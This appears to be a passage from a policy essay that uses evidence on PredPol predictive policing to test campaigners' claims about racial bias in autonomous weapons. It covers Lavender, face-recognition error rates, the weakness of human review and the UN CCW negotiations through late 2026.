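The Markup's 2023 article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* examined 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield from February to December 2018, leaving out those for places officers had visited in case a patrol had deterred a crime. Fewer than 100 forecasts, under half a percent, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

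The developers measured the share of crimes that fell inside a box, while The Markup's headline figure is the share of boxes in which a crime occurred. By The Markup's measure, the Los Angeles software also did badly, with 46 crimes in about 4,680 boxes, or roughly 1%. By the developers' measure, Plainfield looks respectable, since the forecasts matched 34 of the 336 relevant crimes, or 10%.

Plainfield received about 80 boxes a day and had about one relevant crime a day. Even a perfect forecaster that matched each crime with one box would have scored only 1.4%. The score was therefore low mostly because the software issued so many boxes for so few crimes, and it is weak evidence of how well the algorithm ranked places. The low score still matters to residents, because an officer sent to a box will almost never find the predicted crime there. The criminologist David Weisburd told the reporters,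 "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

Better forecasts did not necessarily reduce crime. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols using the software's maps cut crime by 7.4%, compared with no such patrols. Patrols using the analysts' maps cut it by an estimated 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. Five of the paper's seven authors held PredPol stock. Brantingham and colleagues later conceded that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did. Even so, CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluated programmes, presents the 7.4% as a significant improvement over the analysts. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes in a review that a randomised trial of a different place-based model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

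### How PredPol ended

Many police departments stopped using the software, but seldom because of bias. In Los Angeles, Police Chief Michel Moore ended its use in April 2020. According to BuzzFeed News, he attributed the decision to the financial crisis caused by the pandemic, not to activists' objections. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes him on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

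In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to adopt predictive policing, became the first in the country to ban it. The council's vote was unanimous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). KQED reports that the city's police had already dropped the practice in 2017 under a new chief, Andy Mills, so the ban was partly symbolic. Mills supported the ban and said that predictive policing had put officers "in conflict with communities".

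Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup in 2021, 11 had stopped using the software. Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool", and police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, had never passed the forecasts on to individual officers. Police in Decatur, Georgia, still liked the software.

In 2023, *Wired* reported that PredPol, by then called Geolitica, would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, had already hired Geolitica's engineers. Its chief executive told investors this in an August call, described in Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing*. SoundThinking also negotiated for Geolitica's patents and began moving its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software. It told The Markup that it had not bought the crime-prediction code. But it had owned the rival product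 HunchLab since 2018, so the predictive policing business continued after PredPol closed.

### Places and people today

Place-based tools remain common elsewhere. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, counted 32 British police forces that had used them and 11 that had used person-based tools. That report and Statewatch's European survey document how widely police use the technology and how people experience it, but neither includes a controlled comparison like the one in Los Angeles. Independent evaluation is still scarce. Butt (2026) points out that police in Canada continue to use predictive tools without any formal, public government audit of their effects on racial discrimination.

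The evidence of harm is clearer for person-based tools. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people whom the sheriff's office had forecast to commit crimes. At least one in ten of those listed were children, The Markup notes, citing the *Tampa Bay Times*. In Chicago, Black men made up 85% of those with the highest scores on a list of people at risk of shooting someone or being shot, and some had no record of violence. The Chicago figure alone shows only unequal exposure. The review *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024) found little research measuring how much bias comes from skewed arrest records, even for courtroom risk scores, which researchers have studied for much longer.

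### How far the first premise holds

The campaigners' first premise was that predictive policing produces unwarranted disparity and can amplify it. It is well established that PredPol's forecasts fell more heavily on Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods, and the founders' own study of Indianapolis is consistent with this. Whether the disparity was unwarranted depends on the crime. The case is strong for drug offences, because arrests diverge sharply from independent estimates of drug use. It is unproven for burglary and car theft. Victims' reporting varies with race and income, but the known differences are far smaller than the gap in Oakland's drug records.

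Whether predictive policing amplifies bias is more disputed. Simulations show that it can, and Jabri's study suggests that it did in one city's arrests, though the statistical evidence is weak. The Los Angeles trial found no sign that the software made the racial mix of arrests worse than human analysts did, but that comparison can't rule out bias that the analysts shared. A campaigner can defend the premise as a claim about what predictive policing can do, and with more confidence where police forecast drug crime or keep lists of people. Nobody has yet shown that PredPol's burglary forecasts amplified bias.

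## How far the evidence carries over to weapons

PredPol ranked places by their past recorded crime. An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile, and a profile such as the heat and outline of a vehicle contains no police records. A weapon would repeat PredPol's faults only if someone brought biased records into its targeting. The feedback loop would also require its strikes to change the records it uses later.

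### Tanks, gang lists and Lavender

Munitions that recognise only armoured vehicles already exist. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell releases submunitions that scan the ground with infrared and radar sensors and fire when they detect an armoured vehicle. Designers build the target profile from measurements of tanks, not records about people, so a history of unequal policing cannot bias it. The submunition may still hit a tractor by mistake, but that error has little to do with race. It also destroys itself and sends back no record, so there is no feedback loop. A human commander decides where to fire the shell, and biased intelligence could still influence that decision, which is the closest equivalent here to a PredPol forecast.

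An armed police robot that patrols on its own and consults a gang database would be very different. Under the United Nations standards that Human Rights Watch cites, police may use firearms only when life is at risk, so a database entry could not lawfully make someone a target. But it could change how the robot interprets its camera images. Suppose the camera shows a dark object in someone's hand, and the image is nine times as likely if the object is a gun as if it is harmless. If the software assumes that 1% of unlisted people are holding a gun, it puts the probability of a gun at about 8%. If it assumes 10% for people on the list, the same image gives 50%. A robot set to fire above 40% would therefore shoot only the person on the list.

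If police had listed the second person partly because of race, the robot would carry an unwarranted disparity from the database into shootings. A feedback loop could follow, because police often add people to gang databases because of their associates, and a shooting would lead police to look at the associates of the person shot. The third premise holds for this robot, but the robot is imaginary and needs person-based data, which PredPol never used.

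The closest real case is Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the system was trained on data about known militants, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. Officers who checked a sample of several hundred found that it was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, around 3,700 people were wrongly listed. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

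Lavender resembles Chicago's list of people at risk of shooting or being shot much more than it resembles PredPol. But the reported errors in its training data are similar to crime records that misstate what happened. One of Abraham's sources said that the team training the system used the label "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, so people with similar patterns of communication could get high scores.

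War can also distort the data. Abraham quotes a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, which lists frequent changes of phone and address among the signs a targeting system could use. Bombing and evacuation orders force civilians to change both, so the army's own attacks would raise civilians' scores in a system that relied on those signs. The effect would be worse if the army recorded everyone it killed from the list as a confirmed militant and trained the next version on those records. Strikes could plausibly feed back into the data in both ways, though nobody has shown that either happened with Lavender.

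Lavender offers little evidence of racial disparity within a scored population, because nearly everyone it scored was Palestinian. It is more relevant to bias by sex. Human Rights Watch argues that a system trained on military records, in which most fighters are men, may mistake male civilians for combatants, and that further data on male fighters, gathered during use, may lead it to select even more men. Abraham's sources said that their main check on a recommended target was to make sure that he was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

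### Is face recognition the closer precedent?

Face recognition is a better guide than PredPol to a weapon that targets particular people, because such a weapon also has to match a person to a record. The relevant fault is then unequal error rates. The face analysis figures that campaigners usually quote come from a 2018 study, *Gender Shades*, and are out of date, because the companies whose software it tested had greatly reduced those errors by the following year. The figures also measure errors in guessing someone's sex, which is a different task from finding them in a database.

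The newer results are not reassuring. In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, of the software police used to search a national database for faces. The tests included searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. At one low setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of these searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, nearly 140 times the rate for White people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

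The setting is a threshold for how alike two faces must be before the software reports a match. *The Guardian* reported that police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold to reduce the disparity, then reversed the order after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The government has since bought another algorithm, which it says showed no statistically significant bias in testing. Engineers can apparently fix much of the problem, but the police had chosen to get more leads even though the results were less fair. An army short of targets would also be tempted to lower its threshold. One officer told Abraham that the number of people Lavender marked depended on where the army set the threshold.

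These results don't apply to a weapon that detects only the heat or outline of a body, because it doesn't analyse faces. Even where software works less well for one group, the consequences depend on what the weapon does with a match. A false match may kill a bystander, while a missed match may spare someone the army meant to attack. If the weapon holds fire only when it recognises a civilian, a missed match may instead remove that civilian's protection. Katherine Chandler of Georgetown University, writing for the Global Observatory, gives the example of a woman of colour near a military fortification whom the software does not recognise as human.

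More data may not fix such errors. Human Rights Watch describes a researcher who tested a model on someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair. The model predicted that the chair would move forwards, and further training increased its confidence in that prediction.

Privacy International also warns of "transfer context bias", meaning that software may behave unpredictably in settings it wasn't designed for. In a war, face recognition built for policing would have to work amid active fighting and rapidly changing targets, with very little oversight. If conditions differ that much, manufacturers can't use good results from police tests as proof that a weapon is fair. Campaigners have the same problem, because a disparity measured in a British police database, let alone in burglary forecasts for Los Angeles, is a poor estimate of the disparity on a battlefield. Smoke and bad camera angles might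 widen the gap between groups, or they might raise everyone's error rate so much that the gap narrowed while more people died.

### What the officer in between did

Officers made every stop and arrest where PredPol was used, so its history cannot show what happens when software applies force by itself. It does show that people are an inconsistent safeguard. Officers in Plainfield rarely, if ever, used the forecasts, whereas an autonomous weapon would not ignore a target match. In the city that Jabri studied, traffic arrests of Black people appeared to rise inside the forecast boxes, even though officers decided whom to arrest.

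The reporting on Lavender gives more reason to doubt that human review would solve the problem. Abraham's sources said they often spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, find a similar weakness in AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. A human is formally involved, but incentives, opaque systems and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) undermine the check.

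Campaigners recognise that human oversight can be weak. In its June 2026 submission on military AI, Human Rights Watch warned that decision-support systems can weaken the judgement they are meant to assist, and Privacy International argues that an operator may have neither the time nor the understanding to oppose a complex system. But the fourth premise depends on a contrast between weapons that nobody can correct and systems with a person who can. If that person only spends twenty seconds checking that the target is male, the two hardly differ, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave much of the harm in place.

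The campaigners can reasonably answer that a hurried reviewer is still better than none, and that the remedy is to give reviewers time, information and real authority to refuse. If that is the remedy, the distinction between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system matters less for bias than the campaign's slogans suggest.

### Would a machine be less biased than a soldier?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could behave better in war than people do, because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines questioned agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. The argument extends to race, because a sensor that responds to the heat of a tank engine has no racial prejudice against the crew.

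Human Rights Watch replies that people can check their biases and be held to account. Experiments give the first point some support. In a simulation by the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues, volunteers were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and more likely to shoot unarmed Black men by mistake. When Correll's team later tested police officers, the officers' reaction times showed a similar bias, but their decisions to shoot largely did not. Training or experience may have helped them override their first impulse. However, a laboratory task with photographs is very different from policing a street at night, and the possibility of punishment restrains only officers who think it likely.

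Software has an advantage missing from the reply: a laboratory can test it thousands of times under identical conditions. Nobody could have measured a 140-fold difference in one police officer. This advantage helps only if somebody runs such tests in realistic conditions and acts on the results. Stop Killer Robots argued in March 2026 that simulations can give only an indication of how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that they cannot reliably test more complex ones. Any flaw the tests miss would be in every copy of the weapon.

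Arkin's case is strongest where software has to recognise an object, such as a tank. It is much weaker where software has to classify someone as a militant or a threat, because the software learns those categories from labels that people supplied. If an analyst's prejudice is in that training data, removing the soldier's prejudice at the moment of firing does not help.

### Who would use the weapons, and on whom

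Thompson Chengeta, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, makes an argument that avoids most of these technical disputes. Chengeta expects autonomous weapons to appear in policing and counterterrorism, where states often violate the rights of "people of color and civilians in Muslim communities". The history of armed drones fits this prediction well, since most US drone strikes outside conventional wars have been in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The war in Ukraine, where two industrial states use increasingly automated drones on each other's soldiers, fits less well but does not refute the prediction, which does not cover wars between armies.

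The argument still needs an explanation of what autonomy adds to the weapons these governments already have. Autonomy removes the soldier who might refuse to fire. The mere threat of automated violence could also keep people from protesting and so help tyrants stay in power, a point Human Rights Watch takes from the philosopher Peter Asaro. Both effects seem plausible, and neither requires a biased algorithm. But they are predictions about politics, which the evidence on PredPol doesn't test.

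People controlled the best-known armed police robots. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached an explosive to a bomb disposal robot and killed Micah Johnson, who had shot five officers dead. Officers chose the target, steered the robot and set off the charge. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme circumstances, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Campaigners can fairly cite Dallas as proof that police will use a robot to kill when they see a need, and Privacy International adds that military technology tends to spread to policing. But neither city proposed to let software decide whom to kill. San Francisco's reversal also suggests that local politics can stop police from using armed robots well before any treaty does.

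### How governments received the argument

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2021 they considered a draft that named "social biases, including gender and racial bias" as a concern. Chandler reports that some states welcomed the phrase, while others opposed it, arguing in part that researchers had yet to establish whether AI systems were biased.

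By 2021 that objection was weak for AI in general. Chandler cites a review of 133 biased systems, of which 44.2% showed gender bias and 25.7% showed both gender and racial bias. The review covered only biased systems, so its figures describe the kinds of bias that occur and cannot show how common bias is. The objection was stronger for weapons, and Chandler concedes that there was less research on military AI.

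By September 2024 the draft no longer referred explicitly to race and mentioned only unwanted bias in data sets and automation bias. *Whitepaper on algorithmic bias in (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2024) criticised this as too narrow. InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), a project funded by Stop Killer Robots, listed bias among the deadlocked issues in that year's sessions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a later revision replaced "detect, correct or mitigate" with "prevent and mitigate" and dropped a specific reference to AI models so that the clause would also cover other software.

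GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of the draft that went into the 2026 talks, asks states to do what they can against "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". A separate clause covers automation bias, and neither clause mentions race or gender. Stop Killer Robots wanted the term "algorithmic bias" instead, and cautioned that states can reduce bias but never eliminate it. The word "unintended" excludes the case that worries Acheson, in which someone deliberately programs a weapon to seek out an ethnic group. Other rules would still apply to that case, including the draft's own prohibition on attacking civilians.

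Two less conspicuous provisions in the same draft would probably have done more to reduce bias. One would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. That would interrupt a feedback loop during a mission, though an army could still retrain the software on skewed records afterwards. The other would restrict the weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out targeting people, so most of the argument about racial bias would no longer apply. Both provisions were recommendations. The draft's rules of humanitarian law apply only in armed conflict, so they would not cover a police robot on an ordinary patrol. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers policing as well.

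In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the references to bias. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a United Nations meeting. *The Washington Post* then revealed changes made to the text in the last hours. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that provisions on ethics and on predictable, reliable operation were also removed, but does not list the bias clause among the deletions. For the campaigners, human review was the more serious loss, since their fourth premise depends on someone being able to catch a biased result. Even so, Human Rights Watch judged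 the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

Those negotiations did not begin. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at the treaty's review conference in November initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, after a night of concessions, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Under the consensus rule, a single government can keep any mention of bias out of the instrument.
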